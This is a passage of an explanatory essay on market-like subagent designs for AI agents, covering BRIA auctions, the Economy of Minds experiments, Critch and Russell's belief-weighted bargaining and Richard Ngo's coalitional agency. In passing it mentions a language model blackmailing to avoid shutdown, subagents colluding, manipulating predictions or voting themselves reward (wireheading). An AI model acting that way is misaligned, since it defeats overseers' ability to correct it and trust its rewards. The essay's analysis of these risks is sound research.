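Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent then needs an average reward of 0.55. Always taking the sure payment yields 0.45 and always betting yields 0.5, so the agent has to switch between them nearly every round. A hypothesis that predicted 0.9 from the bet would lose about 0.4 per test, and the agent could reject that hypothesis as long as it kept testing it occasionally.

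The criterion also handles the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. If a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises exactly that amount, every test yields the promised reward, so a BRIA can't keep rejecting it. More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees some minimum payoff, a BRIA's average reward will in the limit be at least that high.

The criterion doesn't always determine what an agent does, especially when its rewards depend on another agent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure with a single fixed move. In a prisoner's dilemma, that includes mutual cooperation.

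### Bids limited by wealth

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis starts with no wealth but receives a small allowance every round, such as 1/(n·i²) units for hypothesis i in round n. It bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

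The allowance must give each hypothesis an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round must shrink towards zero. In the example, this total is about 1.64/n units in round n.

The proof that the agent doesn't overestimate relies on the bidders' limited wealth. Whenever a bid exceeds the reward, the winner loses the difference. No bidder can bid more than it owns, so total losses can't exceed the allowances plus the gains from rounds in which the reward exceeded the bid. After 1,000 rounds, the allowances total about 12.3 units, so the average overestimation is at most about 0.012 per round.

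Coverage follows from the same accounts. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate and still doesn't win, it must have less wealth than it promised, and therefore less than 1 unit. But its allowances add up without limit, so if this keeps happening, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, which are its tests.

The guarantee applies to the long run, which may be very long. Suppose hypothesis number 10 is better than the current winner, which bids 0.5 every round. With the example allowance, number 10 needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid it. An allowance of 1/(i²·√n) also meets both requirements and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds. But this allowance pays for more tests of bad hypotheses, so the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.10.

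The construction also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Every BRIA needs some extra time, because otherwise one hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

### A myopic theory

The BRIA theory is myopic because it requires the agent to maximise the reward of the current round, whatever the effect on later ones. This can leave the agent worse off than if it followed a simple fixed habit.

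For example, suppose that in a normal round option A gives a reward of 0.5 and option B gives 0.6, but choosing B reduces the next round's reward to 0.1 whatever the agent does. The round after that is normal again. An agent that always chose A would average 0.5, and one that always chose B would average 0.35. A hypothesis that recommends B, and promises 0.6 in normal rounds and 0.1 in bad ones, always delivers the promised reward, so a BRIA has to match it and averages 0.35.

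A chain of payments can avoid this, because a subagent that leaves the world in a worse state gets a lower price from the next buyer. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another possibility, letting hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions.

### The Hyena problem

When a system sells each action separately, an outsider can ruin a long plan by buying one essential step. The system could instead sell a whole sequence of actions, along with the right to the reward, for a lump sum. It would then need a rule for what happens when someone offers the owner more than the owner paid.

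Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Sam Eisenstat show what can go wrong if the owner has to sell. In their example, a bidder can buy an action on day 1. A coin is tossed on day 2, and on day 3 the action pays 15 if the coin landed heads and 5 if it landed tails. The action is worth 10 on average, more than any other action, so a sensible bidder will pay up to 10 for it.

A second bidder, the "Hyena", waits for the toss. After heads, it offers just over 10 for a reward that is now certain to be 15, and the owner has to accept. After tails, it offers nothing. The first bidder gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, for an average of

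0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

Having paid 10, it loses 2.5 on average.

Bidding 7.5 instead doesn't solve the problem, because the Hyena can take the plan for just over 7.5. If the first bidder pays p, its average return is about (p + 5)/2, which covers the price only if p is at most 5. An action with a guaranteed reward of 6 would therefore win the auction, even though the risky action is worth 10.

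Competition among several Hyenas after heads would help the first bidder by pushing the price towards 15 and the first bidder's average return back towards 10. The first bidder could also set a separate resale price for each result of the toss. But it would then have to track every event that might change the plan's value, whereas at the start it needed only an estimate of the average.

### Incumbency advantage

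Letting owners refuse to sell stops the Hyena but can protect a mediocre subagent that is already rich. Suppose the system sells control in blocks of 100 days, with no resale. The incumbent has 60 units and earns 5 a day when in control. A newcomer would earn 8 a day but has only 50 units. The incumbent wins the first block with a bid of 51, earns 500 and finishes with 509. The newcomer still has 50, so the incumbent can win every later block at the same price, and the system forgoes 300 units of reward each time.

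This is incumbency advantage, in which a subagent that is already rich stays in control without being the best. If the two subagents have different goals, this may also entrench the incumbent's goals. A block is worth 800 units to the newcomer and only 500 to the incumbent, but the newcomer lacks the cash to win it. An allowance of 1 unit a day would give the newcomer 550 units by day 500, enough to beat any sensible bid from the incumbent. Longer blocks make the problem worse, because they are worth more to the incumbent and come up for sale less often.

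Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current owner a small fraction of its wealth at each step, to discourage it from holding out. At 1% a step, an owner that earns 5 units a step could not build up more than about 500. Idle specialists would pay nothing, but an owner that waited 100 steps for a reward would lose about 63% of its balance, which would also discourage long plans.

### Economy of Minds

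In Economy of Minds, the system of language-model subagents, each subagent's bid stays fixed. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving every subagent the same bid, and using Holland's method, in which each subagent bids a fraction of its wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Subagents also pay a periodic rent, so they can go bankrupt by staying idle as well as by overpaying.

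Qi and colleagues prove a theorem about the bids that survive. For a situation that keeps recurring, let V be the highest average income any eligible subagent could earn by acting, counting both the reward and the next winner's payment. Let b be the highest bid among subagents that keep winning there forever, and let ε be the largest premium a newcomer adds to its first bid. Then

V − ε ≤ b ≤ V.

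A subagent that bids more than it earns loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt, which sets an upper limit on surviving bids. If the highest surviving bid is too low, a skilled newcomer can bid slightly more and still make a profit. Bad luck may bankrupt that newcomer, but each one has some chance of surviving forever, and if enough of them arrive, one will. With V at 10 and ε at 0.5, the highest surviving bid lies between 9.5 and 10. The subagent that makes this bid must earn at least that much on average, so the subagent in control is nearly the best available.

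The theorem assumes that skilled newcomers keep appearing and that average incomes stay constant. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because a subagent's income depends on the next winner's bid, and the population of bidders keeps changing.

Qi and colleagues also prove that "malicious" subagents go bankrupt, but they define these as subagents that bid more than they earn. A subagent with a harmful goal would survive if it earned at least as much as it bid. A group that shares money could also survive, because payments between members don't change the group's total wealth. A member that loses 2 units per auction can stay solvent if another earns 3 and passes on 2.

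In the experiments, Qi and colleagues limited what each subagent could do. Some could write only short outputs, some had a single tool, and others had a narrow role such as planning or checking. Their comparisons included single agents without these limits.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct (Llama-3.1-8B) | 15.9 before training, 57.0 in the best run | Single agent: 51.9 |
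| Financial research, % correct | 45.0 before training, 60.0 after | Single agent: 45.0; debate among agents: 50.0; self-improving agents (GEA): 50.0 |
| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 on average, 20.0 in the best run | GEA: 1.8 on average, 5.0 in the best run |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent: 43.1; specialised search program (DOSA): 80.2 |
| Data transfer between clouds, cost in dollars (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | Evolutionary coding agent (OpenEvolve): 930 |

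The mathematics result is weaker than the best run suggests. The average run scored 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. The financial test had only 20 questions, so a lead of 10 percentage points is a difference of two questions.

Qi and colleagues also tested the system on the financial task with parts of the economy removed. The full system averaged 52.5% in this comparison. Without auctions it averaged 48.0%, a difference of less than one question. Without mutated copies of rich subagents, the average fell to 33.5%, and without corrected versions of failed ones it fell to 26.0%. On this task, at least, most of the benefit seems to come from replacing subagents rather than from how they compete for control.

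The populations had only 10 to 17 subagents. According to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), the team plans to compare such groups with stronger single models at equal computing budgets. Until then, it's unclear how much of the improvement a single agent could match with the same amount of computation.

The subagents that survived had mostly become more careful. On the scientific task, descendants of a single "executer", whose job was to carry out derivations, took part in nine of eleven successful episodes. The original executer's instructions had four general points about showing the algebra and checking signs. After five generations, the instructions had eight points, including comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. These descendants had developed partly on cosmology problems, but their checks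 also helped with protein purification.

As the executers took over this checking, the system often stopped using separate verifiers. An early success took ten steps and involved all five roles. A later one took three steps, although the population still included verifiers. On the data-transfer task, successful subagents learned to run checks that used few resources before actions that used many, such as looking for broken code before asking for an official score.

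Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would take over by adding a subagent with all four tools to the financial economy. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then dwindled to one, while two families of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. The generalist's instructions had accumulated broad cautions about every kind of financial question, whereas a specialist in company filings had learned to check the exact company, filing type and fiscal year. All these subagents served the same task, so the experiment selected between skills rather than conflicting goals.

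## How wealth could decide what the system values

When a subagent wins an action auction, it controls the system for a while, but an external reward still determines whether its actions count as a success. The competition could also decide what counts as success. Parties with different goals could agree in advance on a joint policy that gives more weight to the goals of whoever predicts better. Alternatively, subagents could hold an election and spend the wealth they have earned on votes about what the system should value.

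### Agreements with fixed weights

The simplest agreement gives each party's goal a constant weight. The economist John Harsanyi proved that this is enough if the parties all maximise expected utility and hold the same beliefs. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises the expected value of

w₁ · U₁ + w₂ · U₂

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions.

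The foraging robot's food and predator subagents could choose among three plans, worth (6, 2), (4, 5) and (3, 4) to them. If the food subagent's goal has weight w and the predator subagent's has weight 1 − w, the plans score 2 + 4w, 5 − w and 4 − w. The first plan wins if w is above 0.6, and the second wins if w is below 0.6. The third plan, which is not Pareto optimal, never wins. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine w. The subagents could bargain over it, or it could reflect how much wealth each held when they made the agreement.

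### A bet about a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can leave everyone worse off when beliefs differ. In its example, a robot can give a whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or give each of them half. Both have a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

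If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each has a utility of 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and Bob, by his own beliefs, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't follow it. If Alice's weight is r, the robot's options score 30r for giving her everything, 20 for sharing, and 30(1 − r) for giving Bob everything. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so the robot always gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, and shares if r is in between. At exactly 1/3, sharing ties with giving Bob everything, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still get at most 20. Similarly, Bob would get at most 20 if r is exactly 2/3.

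The policy works if the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. The weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, and the options score 27 for giving Alice everything, 20 for sharing and 3 for giving Bob everything. If the cake is green, the scores are reversed. Any starting weight for Alice between about 18% and 82% leads to the same policy. The disagreement must be large, however. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, so they would rather share.

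Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27 from the bet, because their utilities add up to only 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if they share, whatever colour the cake turns out to be. They agree to the bet because each expects to win, much as traders with mistaken beliefs willingly bet away their future consumption in a complete market. The bet is Pareto optimal only when each person's prospects are judged by that person's own beliefs.

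### Why accurate predictions shift the weights

Critch and Russell's theorem covers any finite series of decisions. Each party has its own model of how the world works and its own utility function, and the policy can remember everything the system has observed. A Pareto-optimal policy has some starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any observations o, it chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

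P₁(o) is the probability that party 1 assigned to those observations in advance, taking the system's past actions as given. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility that party 1 expects from the action under its updated beliefs. Conversely, any policy of this form with positive weights is Pareto optimal.

The proof relies on the system being able to choose a policy at random before it starts. If one policy gives the two parties expected utilities of (10, 0) and another gives (0, 10), tossing a coin between them gives (5, 5). Any weighted average of achievable pairs is therefore achievable too, so the pairs form a convex set. Every point on the upper-right edge of a convex set maximises w₁x + w₂y for some weights, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, each calculated using that party's beliefs.

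This sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary single agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. With probability w₁, the world works as party 1 believes and the agent has party 1's utility function. With probability w₂, the same holds for party 2. The agent's best policy is to update by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. After it observes o, the probability that it is in party 1's world is proportional to w₁ · P₁(o), which is the weight in the theorem.

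*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that the result has the same algebra as Bayesian updating but a different meaning. The system gives more weight to the better predictor's values because the parties agreed to this, not because it has discovered that those values are correct.

Each observation multiplies the ratio of the two parties' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. A party's weight therefore behaves like a Kelly bettor's share of wealth, except that it gives the party influence over what the system pursues instead of over a price.

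The observations that shift the weights don't have to be related to either party's goal. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet 100 dollars on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects none of their other decisions, but it determines who gets the money. Suppose the food and predator subagents start with equal weights, and the robot keeps seeing tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The food subagent knows this, while the predator subagent thinks the coin is fair. At first the robot follows the plan worth (4, 5). Because the food subagent predicts the tosses better, its weight rises, passing 0.6 after about 20 tosses on average. The robot then switches to the plan worth (6, 2) and takes less care to avoid predators.

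If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights never change. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's result from their theorem in this way. A goal therefore gains weight only because the party that holds it predicts well, not because of what the goal is.

Learning can also stop the weights from moving. Suppose two parties consider the same two hypotheses about the coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time, which is true, and that it is fair. One party starts out 90% confident in the true hypothesis and the other 10%. As they see more tosses, both become almost certain of the truth and their predictions converge. The probability the first party gave to the whole sequence approaches 9 times the probability the second gave. If they started with equal weights, the weights settle at 90% for the first party and 10% for the second.

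### How parts of one mind could keep a bargain

Critch and Russell had separate owners in mind, such as a family sharing a robot or two countries that might build one AI system together instead of racing. They assume the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that the system will carry out the policy once the parties choose it. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would want to cancel the deal. A treaty might prevent two countries from backing out, but the parts of a mind have no court to enforce their agreements.

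Economists and psychologists have long studied a similar problem within a single person. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) cites Thomas Schelling's 1978 article on "egonomics", in which he treated a person's present and future selves as players in a game who share a body but have different preferences. The dieter who buys ice cream and the dieter who eats it at midnight have different information, time horizons and aims. Richard Thaler similarly modeled a person as a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer".

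George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, worked out a fuller account, which he called picoeconomics. Its subagents are "interests", patterns of behaviour that form around a particular kind of reward and last only as long as they obtain some of it. They conflict because people and animals discount the future hyperbolically. The present value of a reward A at a delay of D days is roughly

A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.2 and a person can have either 60 units of reward on one day or 100 units five days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, the options are worth 20 and 25, so the person plans to wait. On the day itself they are worth 60 and 50, and the person takes the smaller one. With a constant discount factor, the order would never reverse.

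The long-range interest can prepare for the moment when it will be weaker. In an experiment that Ainslie published in 1974, some of the pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to keep a tempting small reward from appearing later. People can also make rules for themselves, which in Ainslie's account work through self-prediction. If giving in today makes the person likely to give in next time, the value of the later choices counts in today's choice too. Four such choices, ten days apart, are worth about 101 in total if the person always takes the smaller reward and 104 if the person always waits, so waiting is the better choice even on the day of temptation. The rule enforces itself only as long as the person expects it to hold, and a single lapse can undermine it.

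In picoeconomics, reward is the currency and also the standard by which the interests compete. They can't vote to change what is rewarding.

### Ngo's market, auction and election

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, lists picoeconomics among his influences. In his model, traders inside a single agent bet on beliefs, bid for control of actions, vote on values and sometimes merge. Ngo calls the model messy and hacky, and credits many of its parts to Garrabrant and Demski.

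Traders earn money by predicting the agent's future sensory experiences, or by taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on bids to control the next N steps, on votes about which actions to reward and which states of the world to value, and on the computation needed to work out these trades. New traders enter over time, and simpler ones tend to come first. Two traders that do similar computations can save money by merging, though Ngo hasn't worked out how a merger would happen and suspects the general problem is intractable.

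Ngo hasn't settled how to count the votes either. Suppose they count in proportion to the money spent. A food trader has 60 units, a predator trader has 40, and each spends a tenth of its wealth on votes. Food then receives 60% of the vote and safety 40%. This leaves the traders with 54 and 36 units. If the predator trader then wins 18 units from the food trader by predicting better, it has 54 and the food trader has 36. If each spends a tenth of its wealth again in the next election, safety receives 60% of the vote and food 40%.

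In Ngo's model, as in Critch and Russell's agreement, better predictions shift the weights. Ngo's model also has feedback from values to weights, which Critch and Russell's theorem lacks, because the election changes what earns money. Once the traders have voted to reward food less, the food trader earns less from each delivery, so it can afford fewer votes the next time.

Voting also reduces a trader's wealth, much as consumption does in Blume and Easley's markets. Suppose two equally accurate traders start with equal wealth, and one spends 4% of it on votes each period while the other spends 1%. The first casts four times as many votes at first, but if votes bring in no extra income, the second casts more after about 45 periods. A trader that cares intensely about the system's values can therefore lose influence over them by spending too much on votes early on.

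Ngo expects the winners to state their values in the concepts they already use for prediction and action, because maintaining a second set would take more computation. A trader that predicts well by tracking the distance to the nearest moving object would probably vote on that distance rather than on a separate notion of safety.

He also argues that a change in an agent's concepts affects both its beliefs and its goals, because the agent represents both with the same concepts. Standard decision theory treats the two as separate. His example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven. If the believer comes to think that souls and heaven don't exist, he can drop the goal or replace it with a similar one, such as avoiding torture while alive. To keep the old goal unchanged, he would have to go on reasoning about a world he no longer believes in.

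The argument makes it plausible that a system's values will concern things it models well, but it gives much less reason to expect any particular values. A trader with an excellent concept of a predator can use that concept to vote for avoiding predators or for hunting them.

### From an election to a coalition

In 2025 Ngo developed the model into a proposal he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent is a group of subagents that both compete and cooperate. He objects to Harsanyi's fixed weights because they are inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every additional slice of cake equally. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities then gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or makes every division equally good. They might also value fairness between them, but no weighted sum of their two utilities includes it. Each also has a reason to lie about how much they want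 the cake.

Ngo would therefore have subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over outcomes. A complete policy agreed in advance could be Pareto optimal, but the parties would have to specify what to do in every situation, including ones they can't foresee. They can apply a procedure to new situations as they arise. The procedure should be incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece.

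Ngo recommends a prediction market for beliefs and suggests an auction for actions. A trader that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but one that wants the plan to happen has to coordinate every part. The auction would be like the one used to build BRIAs, where bidders lose money if they overstate a plan's value.

Neither mechanism works for values, because no observation can settle whether food ought to matter more than safety in the way that the weather settles a bet on rain. Ngo therefore uses random-ballot voting, a rule that Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for an imaginary parliament of moral theories. The system draws one ballot at random, so each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A subagent's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so if subagents can't make deals, each does best by naming its real favourite. Because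 the rule is random, it also avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that no deterministic way of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

The rule encourages compromise. Suppose the food subagent has 60% of the votes and the predator subagent has 40%. Each gives its own favourite option a utility of 1 and the other's favourite a utility of 0. If each votes for its favourite, their expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If a third option is worth 0.8 to each of them, both gain by switching all their votes to it.

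But bargaining also rewards threats. If the predator subagent can credibly back an option that is worth −1 to the food subagent, the food subagent's expected utility without a deal falls to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

It would now accept a compromise worth only 0.3. Ngo acknowledges that the rule has this weakness.

The election produces a probability distribution, and Ngo suggests judging plans by how far their expected results diverge from it. If the votes are 60% for a day of foraging and 40% for a day of hiding, a plan that leads to foraging with probability 0.7 has a relative entropy of about 0.02 from the vote. For a plan that leads to foraging with probability 0.95, the figure is about 0.56, so the system prefers the first plan. A system that instead maximised the subagents' utilities with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would forage every day.

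Lee and colleagues represent goals as probability distributions from the start, so they don't need a separate election. They suggest, for example, that a large language model may contain a prior for self-preservation, which could appear as blackmail when someone threatens to shut the model down. When their framework pools such a prior with others, the prior's weight affects both what the system predicts and what it pursues.

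Ngo conjectures that ordinary expected-utility maximisers would also arrive at his procedure if they bargained well over how to make decisions together. If so, the market's prices would be the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote would be its goals. He cites as support Critch's work, in which parties stake their influence on their disagreements about the future. That work supports using bets to settle disagreements about facts, but it gives no reason to let subagents use their winnings to buy votes on values. The 2025 proposal doesn't specify how subagents get their vote shares.

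In a follow-up, *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, Ngo adds that a coalition can act consistently and still work badly. His example is North Korea, which acts consistently because it represses dissent instead of resolving it. He calls an agent well-founded if conflicts between its subagents don't create conflicts inside those subagents. A country whose eastern and western halves are in conflict can split and leave each half intact, but if two factions live side by side in every town, their conflict divides every town and they can't separate cleanly.

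Ngo thinks repression makes the average outcome worse but reduces the risk of disaster, so it suits an agent that couldn't survive a large loss. He would like subagents to agree on "peace treaties" that rule out exploiting one another's internal conflicts. One reader objected that a body should not leave an infected part in peace. The same objection would apply to a subagent that was gaming the economy's rules, because a treaty that protected the others would protect it too.

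### A trader that creates its own luck

A trader in Ngo's model can control actions and bet on what happens next. A commenter argued that the trader's best strategy is to create chaos that only it can predict. Traders in a pure prediction market can do something similar through self-fulfilling predictions, but control of actions makes it much easier.

Suppose a trader with 10% of the wealth controls whether the robot turns left or right, and chooses each turn from a secret list. The other traders can only give each direction a probability of 0.5. If all the traders follow the Kelly betting rule, the ratio of this trader's wealth to everyone else's doubles with every turn, and after four turns it has 64% of the total.

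The other traders can limit their losses by refusing to bet on turns that a rival controls. The manipulator also has to win the auction, so it profits only if its bets earn more than control costs. Ngo discusses a different worry, that a rich trader might deprive the others of income by keeping the agent somewhere with nothing left to predict. He argues that most traders would vote to give that outcome a very low reward, so the strategy works only for a trader that already has a large share of the wealth. Traders could vote against chaos in the same way, but the manipulator may reach a majority before they do.

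Another commenter noticed a circularity in how traders are paid. Traders can earn money by raising the agent's expected future value, and that expectation may come from the market's prices. A trader that acts and bets at the same time could push up the price of a good outcome and then collect payment for the improvement. Paying only for rewards that have arrived would prevent this, but traders working on slow projects would earn nothing for a long time.

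### A trader that votes itself a reward

A rich trader could also vote to reward something it can already do. This is a form of wireheading, getting reward by tampering with what counts as reward. The commenter who raised the problem expected it to happen by default. Ngo doesn't think a model should rule it out completely, since people join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. But he gives several reasons why it might be uncommon.

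The first obstacle is competition for control. Suppose a rich trader spends 2 units a turn on votes to make the system pay 10 units a turn for making the robot stand still. Any trader can make the robot stand still, so rivals will bid up to 10 for control. The rich trader has to pay nearly 10 to keep control, so after paying for the votes it loses about 2 a turn. To profit, it would have to make the system reward something only it can do, which Ngo considers much harder.

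The commenter replied that a trader with most of the money doesn't need a unique skill. If its rivals can bid only 3, it pays just over 3 for control and makes nearly 5 a turn after buying its votes. This is an incumbency advantage in which the incumbent also pays to keep the rules in its favour. The result also depends on who receives the payment, because under the Hayek Machine's rule that a winning owner pays itself, high bids would cost the incumbent nothing.

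Ngo also suggests making each additional vote more expensive, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² units. A trader that spends 100 times as much as another then gets only 10 times as many votes. The commenter agrees that this would help, but notes that good new ideas would also take longer to gain influence.

Quadratic voting discourages the mergers that are supposed to save computation in this model. Two traders that spend 50 units each get about 14 votes between them, but if they merge and spend 100 units, they get only 10. A rich trader could also split into 100 small ones and get 100 votes for its 100 units, so the rule needs some way to recognise copies.

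The commenter thought the only real solutions were to explore at random or to give money to other traders at random. Random exploration can correct a mistaken belief about which actions bring reward. But if the votes have already made standing still the only thing the system rewards, an exploratory trip for food earns nothing and seems to confirm that foraging is pointless. Giving money to other traders lets them vote to change the reward. Ngo adds that exploration can also fail because an agent may come to believe that exploring would bring severe punishment and almost stop doing it.

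The same commenter objected that real learning involves some reward that the traders can't vote on. Ngo proposes to represent this reward by subsidising certain traders. Hardwired drives would then be fairly unintelligent subagents with a guaranteed income. For example, humans seem to have a built-in detector of social status, which the model would represent as a trader that cares about status and receives a lot of money from outside.

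A subsidy protects a goal even when its trader earns nothing. If the predator trader receives 1 unit a turn and spends it on votes, while a rich rival spends 9, safety keeps 10% of the vote, or 25% under quadratic voting. The subsidy could also have covered the rent that bankrupted the foraging robot's predator subagent. But the more stability depends on subsidies, the less the traders' competition explains the system's values. The subsidies, set by evolution or a designer, then determine which goals survive and roughly how much they count.

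### Could values have a market after all?

One response to Ngo's claim that values need an election is to give them a market of their own. A commenter suggested using Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's formulation of decision theory, which can represent preferences by two probability distributions over the same events. One is ordinary probability, and the commenter calls the other "shouldness". An event's utility is its shouldness divided by its probability, so an event with a shouldness of 0.4 and a probability of 0.2 has a utility of 2. Traders could then bet on both probability and shouldness in the same kind of market.

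Deciding when a bet on shouldness has won is difficult. The commenter answers that it would depend on what the coalition eventually settles on, and he concedes that this is somewhat circular. Traders in a logical inductor also bet on sentences that no proof may ever settle, but proofs settle enough related sentences to constrain the prices. A market in values would have no comparable constraint. Traders would profit by guessing the future consensus, and a trader rich enough to shape that consensus could make its own bets win.

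### Merging into a single agent

Another objection is that the coalition shouldn't last. If two agents with different goals merge, they should choose a Pareto-optimal outcome, since otherwise one could do better without the other doing worse. As in Critch and Russell's proof, every such outcome maximises some weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities. The merged agent should therefore be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, perhaps after one coin toss to set the weights at the start.

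Even the all-or-nothing division of the cake is sensible on this view. Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 dollars between them, and each values every extra cake as much as the last. Cakes will cost 1 dollar for one of them and 2 dollars for the other, and each is equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money evenly, one gets six cakes and the other three, so each expects 4.5. If they spend it all on whoever has the lower price, that person gets 12 cakes and the other none, so each expects 6. An agent that really valued every cake equally would prefer the gamble.

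Ngo accepts the arithmetic but doubts the deal would last. Each party has a reason to misreport its costs, and the one who ends up with no cake has a reason to back out. An outsider could redirect all the spending by offering a small discount. He compares full merger to a marriage in which one partner decides everything while taking the other's wishes into account. This might be Pareto optimal, but the other partner would have to trust that the arrangement would continue.

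Two AI systems might establish trust by jointly supervising the construction of a successor that runs code they have both inspected. Ngo replies that this works if the code contains an explicit utility function, but not if it is a neural network that neither side can interpret. Even an explicit utility function can be part of a bluff. For example, an agent could claim that it gets very angry without cake, then change itself to make the claim true.

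Another critic argues from biology that successful coalitions stop looking like coalitions. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with separate jobs, but it behaves so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. The critic also notes that simple chess programs pursue a goal competently without any subagents. Ngo accepts that simple parts may have fixed goals. He expects coalitions to matter most for agents that keep forming new concepts, because a subagent that relies on rough experience can still object to a clever plan it doesn't fully understand.

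Critch and Russell's theorem qualifies the claim that a merged agent is an ordinary maximiser. The merged agent's policy maximises expected utility for an imaginary agent in the proof, which doesn't know which party's world it is in. The priority the merged agent gives each party's actual goals keeps shifting for as long as the parties' predictions differ.

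## Whether particular goals come to dominate, and whether they stay dominant

If influence keeps moving towards the subagents that predict or act best, the system may end up pursuing the goal of just one of them. An argument that some kinds of goals must win this way needs three premises:

1. A subagent's influence over the system's values grows with its wealth.
2. Its wealth grows with its success at predicting or at earning reward.
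3. Its goal affects how successful it is.

It would follow that the system comes to hold the values of subagents whose goals make them successful. Without the third premise, successful subagents would still set the values, but nobody could tell from a goal's content whether it was likely to become dominant.

### Influence and success

The link between wealth and influence is a design choice. Critch and Russell derive it from an agreement between the parties, and Ngo builds it into his election, but a logical inductor has no values for wealth to influence. In Economy of Minds, wealth determines which subagents stay in the population and which ones the system copies. Wealth has no effect once training ends, because Qi and colleagues freeze the population and its bids and switch off all payments before testing. Quadratic voting would weaken the link between wealth and influence.

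A subagent's wealth tracks its success only on average and over many rounds, because wealth also depends on luck and starting balance. Success also depends on what the other subagents know. If ten subagents all know where the food is, prices already reflect that knowledge and none of them profits from betting on it. The only subagent that understands some minor subject can earn more than any of the ten, and its goal then gains influence because its knowledge is rare.

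### When the goal makes no difference

The third premise fails if goals are independent of beliefs, skills and saving. Two subagents that bet and save identically keep the same relative wealth forever, whatever they want the money for. Blume and Easley note a similar result for traders with different payoff functions. If two traders tie for the highest survival index and have identical beliefs, each one's consumption stays within fixed multiples of the other's. Starting wealth then largely determines how much influence each goal has.

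When subagents differ in skill, one goal can come to dominate even if skill is unrelated to goals. Imagine 100 subagents with equal wealth, of which 90 want food and 10 want safety. The best predictor eventually holds nearly all the wealth, and there is a 10% chance that it wants safety. The dominance of one goal in the finished system therefore doesn't show that the goal helped its owner win. If the experimenter reran the competition many times, shuffling the goals each time, the winner would want food nine times in ten because that goal was more common at the start.

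One reason to expect this neutral case is that wealth is useful for almost any goal. A subagent that wants safety and one that wants food both benefit from getting rich first, so they have reason to bet and save alike. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined a similar idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals contrary to ours could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence.

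In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objects that people can't copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. The objection is stronger for subagents, which may be far more limited than people. For example, Humphrys's predator subagent can't copy a successful forager, because it can't sense food.

A subagent may also not want to copy its rival. For example, one that cares mainly about the present gains little by saving. Christiano accepts that those who care more about the long term may end up with more influence over it, but treats this as a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

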